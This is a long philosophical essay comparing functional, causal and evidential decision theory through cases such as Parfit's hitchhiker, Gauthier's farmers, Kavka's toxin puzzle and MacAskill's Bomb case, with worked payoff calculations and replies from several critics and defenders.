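- The causal baseline is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If *b* is 50%, one-boxing is better when *p* exceeds 0.2%. But if *b* is above 99.9%, one-boxing is never better, even when *p* is 1. An agent who expects to one-box and trusts the predictor almost completely would therefore go back to two-boxing. Applying the isomorphism to two-boxing as well fixes this, because one-boxing is then better whenever *p* exceeds 0.1%.

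The post also admits that a predictor can defeat the rule by rewarding the agent for choosing her second-best policy, and that an agent who assumed she could find every useful isomorphism might run into contradictions. Its agent falls back on CDT when others use predictions to extort her, but in Mechanical Blackmail a causal agent pays, while Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent refuses. Agents also differ in their ability to find isomorphisms, so they will act differently. The rule is definite enough for a particular agent to follow, but we can't say how its followers will fare without knowing how good they are at finding isomorphisms.

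### Which claims of success survive

Another 2026 defence of FDT, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, reports the charge that nobody will ever be able to define the theory's suppositions, and sets it aside. Defenders can set the charge aside for some of their claims, because once both sides accept a graph, the expected payoffs follow by arithmetic. The graph is hard to dispute when an agent plays against a copy of her own program, or when a predictor runs that program. Game theorists have proved results about such cases without a general account of subjunctive dependence. The 2026 post on pragmatic FDT cites Tennenholtz (2004), whose players submit programs that can read one another's code, and Barasz and colleagues (2014), whose programs can cooperate even when their code differs.

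The claims about the transparent problem and Parfit's hitchhiker also hold when the predictor or driver examines the agent herself, because her rule then causes the prediction. The gains in these cases support choosing rules without conditioning on observations. Updateless CDT makes the same gains, so they don't favour FDT in particular.

We can't uphold Yudkowsky and Soares's broader claim, that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, because we can't check it in problems where nobody knows what FDT recommends. A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests a more modest role for the theory. He thinks people's decision theories are fine, but that people don't know how to formalise problems with very good predictors. If so, FDT would be advice about how to set up a problem before applying standard methods.

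That advice stops helping when people resemble one another only loosely. Suppose two strangers who have both read Yudkowsky and Soares play the prisoner's dilemma for the same payoffs as the twins. Under FDT, each should cooperate if her output raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 0.1 percentage points, and defect otherwise, but neither has any way to tell whether it does.

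## Does a rational disposition make its acts rational?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all agree that Parfit's hitchhiker, while she is still in the desert, has excellent reason to become someone who pays. They disagree about whether she should hand over the money once she is in the city. To get from the first claim to the second, we need something like this:

*Bridging principle:* If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

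Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a related principle in their argument from precommitment, but this principle is older than FDT. David Gauthier defended versions of it from 1975 on, and Derek Parfit tried to refute him in 1984 and again in 2001.

### Access to cooperation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that it is rational to keep agreements even when one could profit by breaking them. He accepts that a rational person maximises her own utility, but applies this standard to her dispositions rather than to each act. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) sums up the view as the claim that a disposition is rational if having it will be best for the agent, as far as she can expect, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

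Trustworthiness qualifies, according to Gauthier, because people make agreements only with those they expect to keep them. Seeming trustworthy and then cheating would be even better, but Gauthier thinks people are too "translucent" for this, meaning others can often tell what they intend. Suppose a neighbour's help is worth $3,000 to a farmer, returning it would cost her $1,000, and the neighbour helps only if he judges that she will return it. If he judges correctly with probability *q*, a trustworthy farmer gains *q* × $2,000 on average and a cheat gains (1 − *q*) × $3,000. Trustworthiness pays better whenever *q* is above 60%.

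Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) removes from the farmer's story anything that might give her an ordinary reason to return the help. Her crops ripen first. She doesn't care about her neighbour, and when the harvest is in, she will sell her farm and retire to Florida, where she will never meet anyone from the district again. He is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor liar. He will help her if and only if she sincerely assures him that she will help him afterwards.

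His argument that she should keep her word runs as follows:

1. Her life will go best if she gives a sincere assurance, even though she will then have to keep it.
2. She can't sincerely assure anyone that she will do something if she believes she will have sufficient reason not to do it.
3. If her reasons come only from the consequences of each act at the time she performs it, she will have sufficient reason not to return the help. She therefore can't give the assurance, and she harvests alone.
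4. She would do better with a way of deliberating that let her give assurances and keep them.
5. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves her aims best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it.
6. It is therefore rational for her to return the help.

An opponent might object to step 4 by saying that she has done as well as a rational person can. Good liars and people who care about their neighbours get richer harvests, but she is neither. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that being a poor liar does. She can return the help, and would if she had sufficient reason. If her reasons come from her aims, he finds it troubling that acting successfully on those reasons should leave her worse off by those same aims.

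The opponent also gains nothing by suggesting that reasons change weight over time, so that the farmer's assurance counts for more when she gives it and her own convenience counts for more when the neighbour's crops are ripe. She can foresee the change, and if she knows when she gives the assurance that her convenience will outweigh it, she can't give it sincerely.

Most critics accept the argument until step 5. They can compare acts with beliefs. A person may have good practical reason to acquire a useful false belief, but it is still false. Likewise, they say, a useful habit of deliberating may lead to an act that is still a mistake. Gauthier replies that truth is independent of how we form beliefs, but single acts have no comparable standard. On his view, acts are rational if they result from good deliberation, and whether deliberation is good depends on its effect on the agent's aims.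 He admits that his opponent's position is consistent, and claims only that an account on which deliberation doesn't defeat itself is better. This is a reason to prefer his account, but a critic can say that single acts do have a standard, which is whether they make things go as well as possible from then on.

### Dying over a coconut

Parfit tests the bridging principle on threats. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see exactly what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and becomes someone who always carries out threats, intending to make the other her slave. The other can keep her freedom only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomb's owner threatens to blow them both up unless she gets a coconut.

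It was rational to become a threat-ignorer. By the bridging principle, it is therefore rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this in *Morals by Agreement*, but later looked for a weaker principle. Parfit distinguishes three versions:

- Version A: it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.
- Version B: it is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
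- Version C: it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better.

Gauthier moved from A to B. Under B, the threat-ignorer can hand over the coconut, since she has just learned that her disposition will kill her. Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved her life some years ago, so acquiring it did make her life go better on the whole, and B again implies that she should die for the coconut. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so that no one can object that slavery would be worse than death. He sees no reason for her to remain loyal to a disposition merely because it was once useful.

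Version C avoids this result, because her disposition is now disastrous. But this version no longer supports keeping promises. Trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements, and sometimes a promise comes due when there is nothing left to negotiate. The hitchhiker is in this position once she reaches the city. Unless she expects to need another lift, being a payer will now only cost her $1,000, so under version C she has no reason to act as one.

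Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person can't drop her disposition at the cash machine, and that nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible. Parfit rejects this, arguing that if only her own desires and dispositions prevent her from acting differently, she could have acted differently in the sense that matters. Gauthier relies on a similar idea when he insists that a rational farmer can return his neighbour's help.

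### When a commitment turns out badly

*Assure and Threaten* contains a more exact test than any of the three versions, and it is the form of Gauthier's view that matters most for FDT. It applies to anyone who has sincerely committed herself to an act that is no longer the best one open to her. She compares two expectations:

- E(keep) is how well she can expect her life to go if she now does the best thing compatible with her commitment.
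- E(none) is how well she could have expected it to go if she had never made any such commitment.

She should keep the commitment if E(keep) is at least E(none). If E(keep) is smaller, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best.

The second expectation needn't correspond to anything she can still do. Gauthier compares her position with making no commitment, rather than with making the best one. He does so because of a case in which a buyer offers $100 for an object that its owner would have sold for $50. The buyer could have made a better offer, but he still gains from the sale if the object is worth more than $100 to him. If he felt free to break any promise more generous than necessary, nobody would trade with him. By contrast, somebody who forgets an important interview and promises to meet a friend "come what may" would have done better to promise nothing,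 and so may break the promise.

The hitchhiker passes the test easily. If she pays, she is $1,000 poorer but alive, whereas she would have died in the desert if she had given the driver no assurance.

The result is different for threats. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share a lane to the public road. Suppose the lane is worth $5,000 a year to each of them, and they split the $2,000 a year it costs to maintain. The farmer nearer the road learns that her neighbour plans to stop paying his half because he expects her to maintain the lane without him. She threatens to let it decay if he stops.

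| | She maintains the lane | She lets it decay |
|---|---|---|
| He contributes | $4,000 each | Not applicable |
| He stops | She gets $3,000, he gets $5,000 | $0 each |

If he believes her, she keeps her $4,000. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her with nothing, whereas she would have had $3,000 if she had never made it. E(keep) is therefore smaller than E(none), and she should maintain the lane alone. The same is true of nearly all threats, because someone who has to carry out a threat that hurts herself can expect to end up worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier accepts that if this test is right, his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence was mistaken.

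FDT gives a different result. Suppose the neighbour decides by modelling how she would respond, but ignores a sincere threat with probability *e*. If her decision function returns "let it decay" after a failed threat, she expects (1 − *e*) × $4,000. If it returns "maintain", he foresees this and stops, and she gets $3,000. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, she should carry out a failed threat whenever *e* is below 25%. This assumes the neighbour gives in to threats he believes. If he resists threats, as Yudkowsky and Soares say functional agents do, her readiness to carry one out gains her nothing, and she should maintain the lane.

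An assurance can also turn out badly through bad luck. Gauthier gives a version of the harvest in which chance affects how much the farmer loses by returning the help. On a scale of how well her life goes, she gets 5 if neither helps the other. If both help, she gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4. Her neighbour gets 9 if neither helps, 10 if she returns his help and 0 if she doesn't.

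She would gain on average from promising to help whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, helping will leave her with 0, less than the 5 she would have had without any promise. By Gauthier's test she should then break the promise, so the only promise she can make is to help if she is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her neighbour, who gets 9 if he declines. He therefore declines, and she gets 5. A functional agent whose neighbour can read her keeps the unconditional promise even when she is unlucky, and averages 6.4.

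The next table compares the theories. The FDT entries assume that the other person's decision depends on an accurate model of the agent.

| What has happened | CDT | Gauthier's 1994 test | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver has brought her to the city after a sincere promise | Refuse to pay | Pay | Pay |
| Her neighbour has helped, but bad luck has made returning it too costly | Don't help | Don't help | Help |
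| Her neighbour has ignored her sincere threat | Maintain the lane | Maintain the lane | Let it decay, if such threats fail less than 25% of the time |
| The letter in Mechanical Blackmail arrives although she had resolved to refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse, if the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1% |
| She sees two full boxes, having made no earlier resolution about them | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B |

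Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's paper among those that explore ideas similar to theirs, but the two theories agree only in the first row. FDT is closer to a view that Gauthier had held earlier and considers again in *Assure and Threaten*. On that view, a person whose threat has failed carries it out if making it was a good gamble given what she knew then. Gauthier gives this up because the farmer now knows that threatening her neighbour has made her life go worse. A functional decision theorist would answer that losing a good bet doesn't show that one should have refused it. That is true, but someone who has lost a bet usually has no further choice to make, whereas the farmer can still save her lane.

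Gauthier's test still allows some threats when he applies it to policies. Suppose a landowner shares twenty such lanes with twenty neighbours and always threatens to let a lane decay, and two of the threats fail. If she carries both out, she has 18 × $4,000 = $72,000. Without the policy she would have had 20 × $3,000 = $60,000, so she should carry them out. Her policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on her if it failed, because no gains from the rest of the policy would make up for the disaster. He admits that such a threat may be the only thing that would save somebody, and that a rational person can't sincerely make it. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who acts on them will do best as judged from every point in time.

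### The armed robber

Parfit's best-known case against the bridging principle comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being identified. The man has a drug that will make him wildly irrational for a while. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him, he won't be able to call the police, and the robber will have little reason to stay.

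Taking the drug is clearly rational. While it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational, since they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The beatings and burnings now do only harm, but they still result from a disposition that was best for him to have, so the bridging principle implies that they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

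This is a decisive objection to the principle as it stands, but not to FDT. An FDT agent compares the outputs of her decision function and doesn't ask whether an act comes from a useful disposition. The robber leaves because he expects the man to ignore threats. In Parfit's revised story, no benefit depends on whether the man burns his manuscripts, so FDT counts burning them as a mistake. FDT's defenders need only a narrower principle, that an act can be rational when the benefit depends on a prediction of that very act. The driver's decision to help depends on a prediction of whether the passenger will pay, so the passenger should pay.

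In his work on deterrence, Gauthier also argued that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently reject the acts it requires. He was answering David Lewis, who had claimed that it might be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack but irrational to do it. Parfit replies that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, and that any acts that follow are unwelcome side effects. On his view, we can want it to be true that these acts will happen without thinking that anyone who performs them is rational.

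A functional decision theorist can accept this for the drugged man but not for the hitchhiker. If the driver is an accurate judge, she can't get the lift without the "side effect" of paying him later, unless he makes a rare mistake. Parfit would say that this shows only how closely the disposition and the act are linked, and not that she has any reason to pay once she is in the city.

### Theories that recommend other theories

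An argument about whole theories underlies these cases. The standard self-interest theory, S, counts an act as rational if the agent can expect it to be the best for her. Gauthier's theory, G, counts an act as rational if it results from a disposition that is best for her. Gauthier originally argued from S that believing G would make our lives go better, so by S's standard it is rational to believe G. He concluded from this that G is true.

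Parfit reports a short refutation suggested by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. S and G are incompatible, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, it doesn't matter what S implies we should believe. Either way, the argument gives us no reason to think that G is true.

Gauthier later argued for G without starting from S, but he still relied on the benefits of believing G. Parfit answers that such benefits are practical reasons to have a belief, but don't make it more likely to be correct. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be worth having but still false. Even without demons, one person might benefit from a belief about rationality and another from a belief that contradicts it, and the two beliefs can't both be true.

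In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it tells its followers to believe some other theory. This differs from failing by its own standard, which happens only if people who successfully follow the theory achieve its aims less well as a result. In a world of translucent people, S is self-effacing but needn't fail by its own standard, because it tells people to become trustworthy if they can, and those who do so benefit. S and G give the same advice about which dispositions to acquire, and disagree only about whether the resulting acts are rational. Nobody in such a world can do everything S counts as rational, because anyone who keeps the selfish disposition has failed to do something very useful, which is to lose it.

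The same holds for CDT in the hitchhiker problem. An agent who follows CDT and gets the chance to become a payer takes it and survives. One who gets no such chance dies because the driver leaves her behind, and he does so because she would have refused to pay in the city. She never reaches the city to refuse, so no act that CDT recommended caused her death. CDT's being self-effacing therefore counts against it only if we accept the earlier premise that a theory of rational choice should not recommend its own replacement, which Parfit rejects.

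Kagan's refutation also applies to any argument for FDT that starts from the premise that CDT recommends adopting FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on CDT for judging decision theories by how much utility their followers get.

### A million dollars for an intention

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for carrying it out. A rich man who is very good at telling what people intend offers to pay an agent $1,000,000 at midnight tonight if he believes then that she intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin will make her miserable for a day but do no lasting damage. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money, which will already be in her account when she wakes up.

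She has excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But at eight, drinking it will only make her ill. If she knows this, and expects to be rational in the morning, she can't intend tonight to drink it. Kavka thought drinking couldn't be rational, so on his view a rational person who can't trick herself misses the million.

The puzzle doesn't depend on perfect detection. Wapner (2024) notes that Kavka assumes it, and Wapner gives estimates of 70% to 80% for the accuracy of existing lie-detection methods. Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and the rich man's test is right 70% of the time. Someone who intends to drink, and does, averages 0.7 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $690,000. Someone who only pretends to intend it averages $300,000.

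Gauthier thinks his test implies that she should drink, because she will be better off with the million and the illness than if she had formed no intention. He imagines that she could have herself tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin at eight. If this convinced the rich man, it would be worth an uncomfortable night. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the couch, so he thinks it must be rational too.

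The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because someone tied to a couch has no choice to make at eight o'clock. Everyone agrees that it could be worth arranging this. Gauthier's critics deny only that a person who is free to leave the glass on the table should drink from it. He knows this, and objects instead that on their view a rational person has to work around her own rationality. He holds that her reasons for forming the intention become her reasons for acting on it, while his critics think that a reason for drinking has to be something good about drinking.

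FDT can support Gauthier's conclusion for a different reason. If she foresees how she will reason in the morning, what she can intend tonight depends on what her decision function will return at eight. She gets the million if it returns "drink" and nothing if it returns "don't drink", so she should drink. But suppose a hypnotist gives her the intention at eleven o'clock, regardless of what her decision function would return in the morning, and the rich man detects it. The million no longer depends on that output, so if she comes to her senses at eight, under FDT she should pour the toxin away. By Gauthier's test she should still drink it, since she is better off than she would have been without the intention.

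### Resolute choice

Gauthier's farmer and the toxin drinker both carry out a plan after they have already received its benefit. Edward McClennen developed a general theory of such behaviour in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts a sophisticated chooser with a resolute one. The sophisticated chooser considers only plans that she predicts she will still want to carry out at each later stage. In the desert, she sees that she won't want to pay in the city, so she rules out the plan to promise and pay. The resolute chooser picks the best plan and then carries it out because it was her plan, even if she would have chosen differently had she faced the later choice without a plan. McClennen argues that the resolute chooser does better, and without spending anything to bind herself.

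Resoluteness matters in ordinary life as well as in the desert case. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, gives the example of a woman who must save a little from many pay cheques to have a comfortable retirement. Each payday, she would rather spend the money and leave the saving to her future self. One missed payment makes almost no difference, but if she reasons like this every time, she will retire poor. She could pay to lock her money away, but if resoluteness can be rational, she doesn't need to, because she can simply decide to save and stick to it.

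Andreou divides the arguments that resoluteness is rational into two groups. The first group is about reconsideration. A person who has made a sensible plan may be rational not to reconsider it, and if she doesn't, she will follow it without asking whether she still wants to. This is a good account of the saver, who would waste time and willpower by deliberating every payday. It doesn't show that the hitchhiker is rational to pay, because she is standing at the cash machine and has already asked herself whether to. In the second group, as in Gauthier's argument, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, so the dispute about his fifth step applies to these arguments too.

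Resolute choice also covers fewer cases than FDT because it requires an earlier plan. An agent who first hears of Newcomb's predictor when two full boxes are in front of her has no plan to stick to, but according to FDT, she should still leave the $1,000.

### Judging characters and acts separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a way to keep what is attractive about FDT without any bridging principle. He thinks its defenders are right to ask what sort of agent to be, which academic decision theorists tend to neglect. But causal decision theory can answer that question too. His Global CDT applies the causal standard to everything we might evaluate, including acts, characters, rules and motives. In each category, the right one has the highest causal expected utility.

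According to Global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, assuming that the other player would use the money badly. But a cooperative character may still be the right one for a player to have, for instance if she will play repeatedly or if other people can tell what she is like. MacAskill says the same about blackmail and the hitchhiker. In these cases, a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

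He mentions an alternative on which the right rules are those that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and the right act is whatever those rules require. He prefers Global CDT, on which an act isn't right just because the right rules require it.

Demski accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes conflate these levels. He says defenders of FDT do so because they think the levels ought to agree: the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best actions. Distinguishing the levels clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't block it. MacAskill has shown that one can evaluate characters and acts separately, but not that a person who gets conflicting verdicts should act on the verdict about acts.

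Demski also tries to use Global CDT against MacAskill. If we can evaluate anything, we can evaluate the output of an agent's algorithm on a particular input. Suppose the predictor in the transparent problem runs the same algorithm as the agent. Changing what the algorithm returns on seeing two full boxes would also change the prediction, so "one box" is the best output, even by a causal standard. Taking both boxes is still the best act, but the agent produces the output by acting, so she can't give the best output and perform the best act. MacAskill could answer that once she sees the boxes, she can cause her act but can't causally affect the predictor's earlier computation. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the causal theorist's view of what is up to her, so evaluating everything separately hasn't avoided the original dispute.

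Another difficulty for MacAskill's proposal is that the right character for the hitchhiker changes over time. In the desert, the right character is that of someone who pays, but once she is in the city, if she will never need another lift, being someone who doesn't pay has the best effects from then on. Global CDT therefore counts both the payment and the character as wrong at the cash machine, much as Parfit's version C does.

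Andreou thinks that conflicts between acts and procedures come from evaluating them in different ways. We can judge either one as a whole or stage by stage. She argues that if we judge both the same way, our verdicts about which alternative is best won't conflict. In the hitchhiker case, for example, promising, riding to the city and paying is the best complete course the hitchhiker can sincerely choose, and the way of deliberating that leads to it is also best as a whole. If we judge only the stage at the cash machine, both paying and the habit of paying cost the hitchhiker $1,000 and bring nothing in return.

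Critics of the bridging principle must therefore assume that a choice should be judged by what can still follow from it. They must also accept that a fully rational person who cannot change herself will die in the desert, even though a promise she is physically able to keep would have saved her. Parfit and MacAskill accept this, and their position is consistent.

Gauthier must assume that an agent's reasons can come from the whole course of action to which her choice belongs. This is attractive in the hitchhiker's case because she actually has the benefit she is paying for. She is alive, and she would not be if she had been someone who refuses to pay. The victim who gets the letter in Mechanical Blackmail has no such benefit. Her readiness to refuse would usually have kept the letter away, but this time it didn't, and refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. To defend her refusal, Yudkowsky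 and Soares must assume that she should also give weight to benefits she would have had if things had gone differently. A reader can agree with Gauthier that the hitchhiker should pay the driver and still reject that assumption.

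## Choosing a known loss: the Bomb case

A victim who refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail loses $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, which has much the same structure, except that the agent loses her life instead of money. He thinks no plausible theory of rational choice could give FDT's answer.

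### The boxes, the note and the principle

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The Right box is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put the bomb in Left, and if it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She wrote the agent a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life but is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

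MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and this can lead to a contradiction. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 defence of the theory, imagines an agent who always does the opposite of what the note predicts, so no prediction in the note could be correct. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a July 2026 post, avoids the problem with a version called Bomb\*, in which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left and puts one there only if the prediction is Right. Yudkowsky and Soares specify the transparent problem in the same way. The calculations below use Bomb\* but keep MacAskill's $100.

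An agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

1. She is choosing what her decision function returns on the input "bomb in Left".
2. If it returns "Left", the predictor's model of her returned "Left" too, so the predictor almost certainly put no bomb in the box. The agent takes an empty box and keeps her $100.
3. If it returns "Right", the predictor almost certainly planted the bomb, and the agent pays $100 to avoid it.
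4. Returning "Left" is better, so she takes Left.

She doesn't doubt that the bomb is there. She just doesn't hold it fixed when she compares the two outputs.

Followers of CDT and EDT both pay the $100. MacAskill thinks every acceptable theory must agree with them, because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs:

Under the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most.

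His reason is that we need expected utility only when we are uncertain. If the agent is certain that Left contains a working bomb, she can see which act is better without calculating anything, and FDT recommends the worse one.

MacAskill expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. Suppose burning is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the figure for death in the hitchhiker problem. She should then take Right, by an ordinary calculation from her current beliefs, if the probability of a working bomb is more than one in 10,000.

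### Before and after she looks

Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. She will take Left if it is empty, so we only need to consider what she does if she sees a bomb there.

| What she does on seeing a bomb | Expected loss before she sees anything | Loss once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* | *D* |
| Take Right | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

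Before she looks, taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. If *D* is $1,000,000, its expected cost is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Once she has seen the bomb, Right is better whenever *D* is more than $100. The two calculations therefore give different answers when *D* is between $100 and $10²⁶.

MacAskill claims that FDT does very badly at getting utility, on any precise reading of that phrase. This is too strong, because among a trillion trillion people who would take Left, only about one burns, and the others each save $100. Demski therefore replies that CDT and EDT, not FDT, fail in Bomb, because they don't maximise expected utility calculated from the prior.

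One reader of the critique thought Bomb exploits a common bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, although they take much larger risks every day. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong 1% of the time, FDT still recommends Left. Of 1,000 people who would take Left, ten pay the fine, for an average loss of $10. Of 1,000 who would take Right, 990 pay $100 each, for an average loss of $99.

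This version is less horrifying, and some readers may find FDT's advice easier to accept. But the ten people who find the fine in Left and still take Left each lose $900 more than they had to. These people know exactly what each box will cost them, so a reader who thinks they chose badly isn't misjudging a tiny probability.

A real person who saw the bomb would also begin to doubt the predictor. Suppose the agent had initially put the chance that the predictor was a fraud who planted bombs for everybody at one in a billion. If she intends to take Left and then sees a bomb, fraud is a thousand trillion times more likely than an honest mistake. But in the calculation she made before looking, the possibility of fraud adds only a tenth of a cent to the expected cost of taking Left, if *D* is $1,000,000. By that calculation she should still take Left, although she is now almost sure that nobody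 ever modelled her. The calculation would favour Right only if she had started with more than one chance in 10,000 of fraud. MacAskill avoids this complication by stipulating that the predictor is as reliable as the story says.

### A lost bet and a bet one can still refuse to pay

Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that making the bet was irrational. Before the predictor acts, a policy of taking Left has overwhelmingly good odds. On Demski's account, when FDT ranks policies, it gives a weight of only one in a trillion trillion to the outcome in which the agent burns, and one agent's bad luck is no reason to change the ranking.

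He also proposes a version of Guaranteed Payoffs that FDT can satisfy, which applies only to agents who have no uncertainty even under the prior probabilities. Bomb doesn't meet this condition, because the predictor might make a mistake. If we remove the predictor and the agent finds a bomb in one box and a $100 charge on the other, FDT also recommends Right, because her decision function no longer influences whether she faces a bomb.

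Vaniver, the commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* at MIRI, similarly compares judging FDT by the one agent who meets the bomb to calling people morons for boarding a plane that then crashed. Vaniver argues that the passengers should be judged by what they knew when they boarded.

These comparisons leave out the choice that makes Bomb difficult. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, and the passengers can't get off the plane, but the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. If a passenger on the falling plane had a parachute, she would have no reason to leave it unused just because boarding had been sensible. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the June 2026 essay, similarly argues that the rarity of the situation doesn't matter, because nothing is uncertain when the agent acts. Demski's comparison shows that taking Left was a good policy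 to have, which MacAskill can accept.

Vaniver has a better example, in which the loser still has a choice. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it correctly, she may demand $2, and if she calls it wrongly, she may pay $1 or back out. The predictor gives her the $2 only if he predicts she would pay if she lost. The bet has no effect on the rest of her life.

An agent who would pay after losing expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has lost should refuse to pay, since paying would certainly cost her a dollar for nothing. But the predictor foresees this and doesn't honour her demand when she wins, so she gains nothing from the bet. Vaniver says the principle prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across the coin's possible outcomes.

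In the coin bet, following Guaranteed Payoffs costs the agent 50 cents on average. A critic can accept this, advise her to bind herself before the toss if she can, and still deny that she has any reason to pay once she has lost. She did agree to the bet, which some readers will feel is why she should pay, but the agent in Bomb agreed to nothing. Vaniver admits that defenders have to justify considering everything connected with the decision rather than only what follows from an act, and that their case for this has been less compelling than Vaniver would like.

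### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, looked for a version of Bomb in which MacAskill's objection works. In his comment on the critique, he supposes that the simulated agent sees no bomb. She takes Left because the box looks empty, so the predictor should leave it empty. If the real agent sees a bomb there, the predictor has made a rare mistake. The prediction didn't depend on what the real agent does when she sees a bomb, so UDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does.

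If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Dai imagines an agent who cares only about what happens to herself. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right. UDT can't give this answer because it can't represent her selfish preferences.

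Another reader replied that even this selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no commitment and that Right was now rational given what she cared about. He had no reply to her unless someone could show that such selfish values are mistaken. He thought the difficulty mattered less for AI systems, since their designers don't need to make them selfish in this way.

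The August 2025 defence relies more heavily on the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* accepts that FDT recommends Left, but denies that the agent knows she will burn when she takes it. In its example, Identical Rooms, Omega tosses a fair coin and puts the agent to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on how it lands. She wakes with no memory of which room it was and may take a box. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. It is pointless to ask what she should do if the coin landed tails, because she can't tell whether it did.

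According to the post, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what she should do given that the bomb is real. The simulated agent sees the same bomb and the same note, so an agent who sees them can't know she is the real one. The post adds that she is both of them, at different times, and has to make one choice for both. If both take Left, the predictor plants no bomb, and the real agent survives and keeps her $100.

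Let *s* be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real person's losses whichever of them she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box. If she is real, taking Left kills her. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *s*) × *D* for Left and $100 for Right. With *D* at $1,000,000, she should take Left only if *s* is above 99.99%.

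But *s* depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Right, both the simulated agent and the real one will see a bomb. If she then thinks she is equally likely to be either, Left has an expected loss of $500,000, so she should take Right. If she expects to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. So whichever box she expects to take, she should take it. A causal agent could reason in the same way, as with Schwarz's blackmail victim, so uncertainty about whether she is the simulation is no reason to follow FDT.

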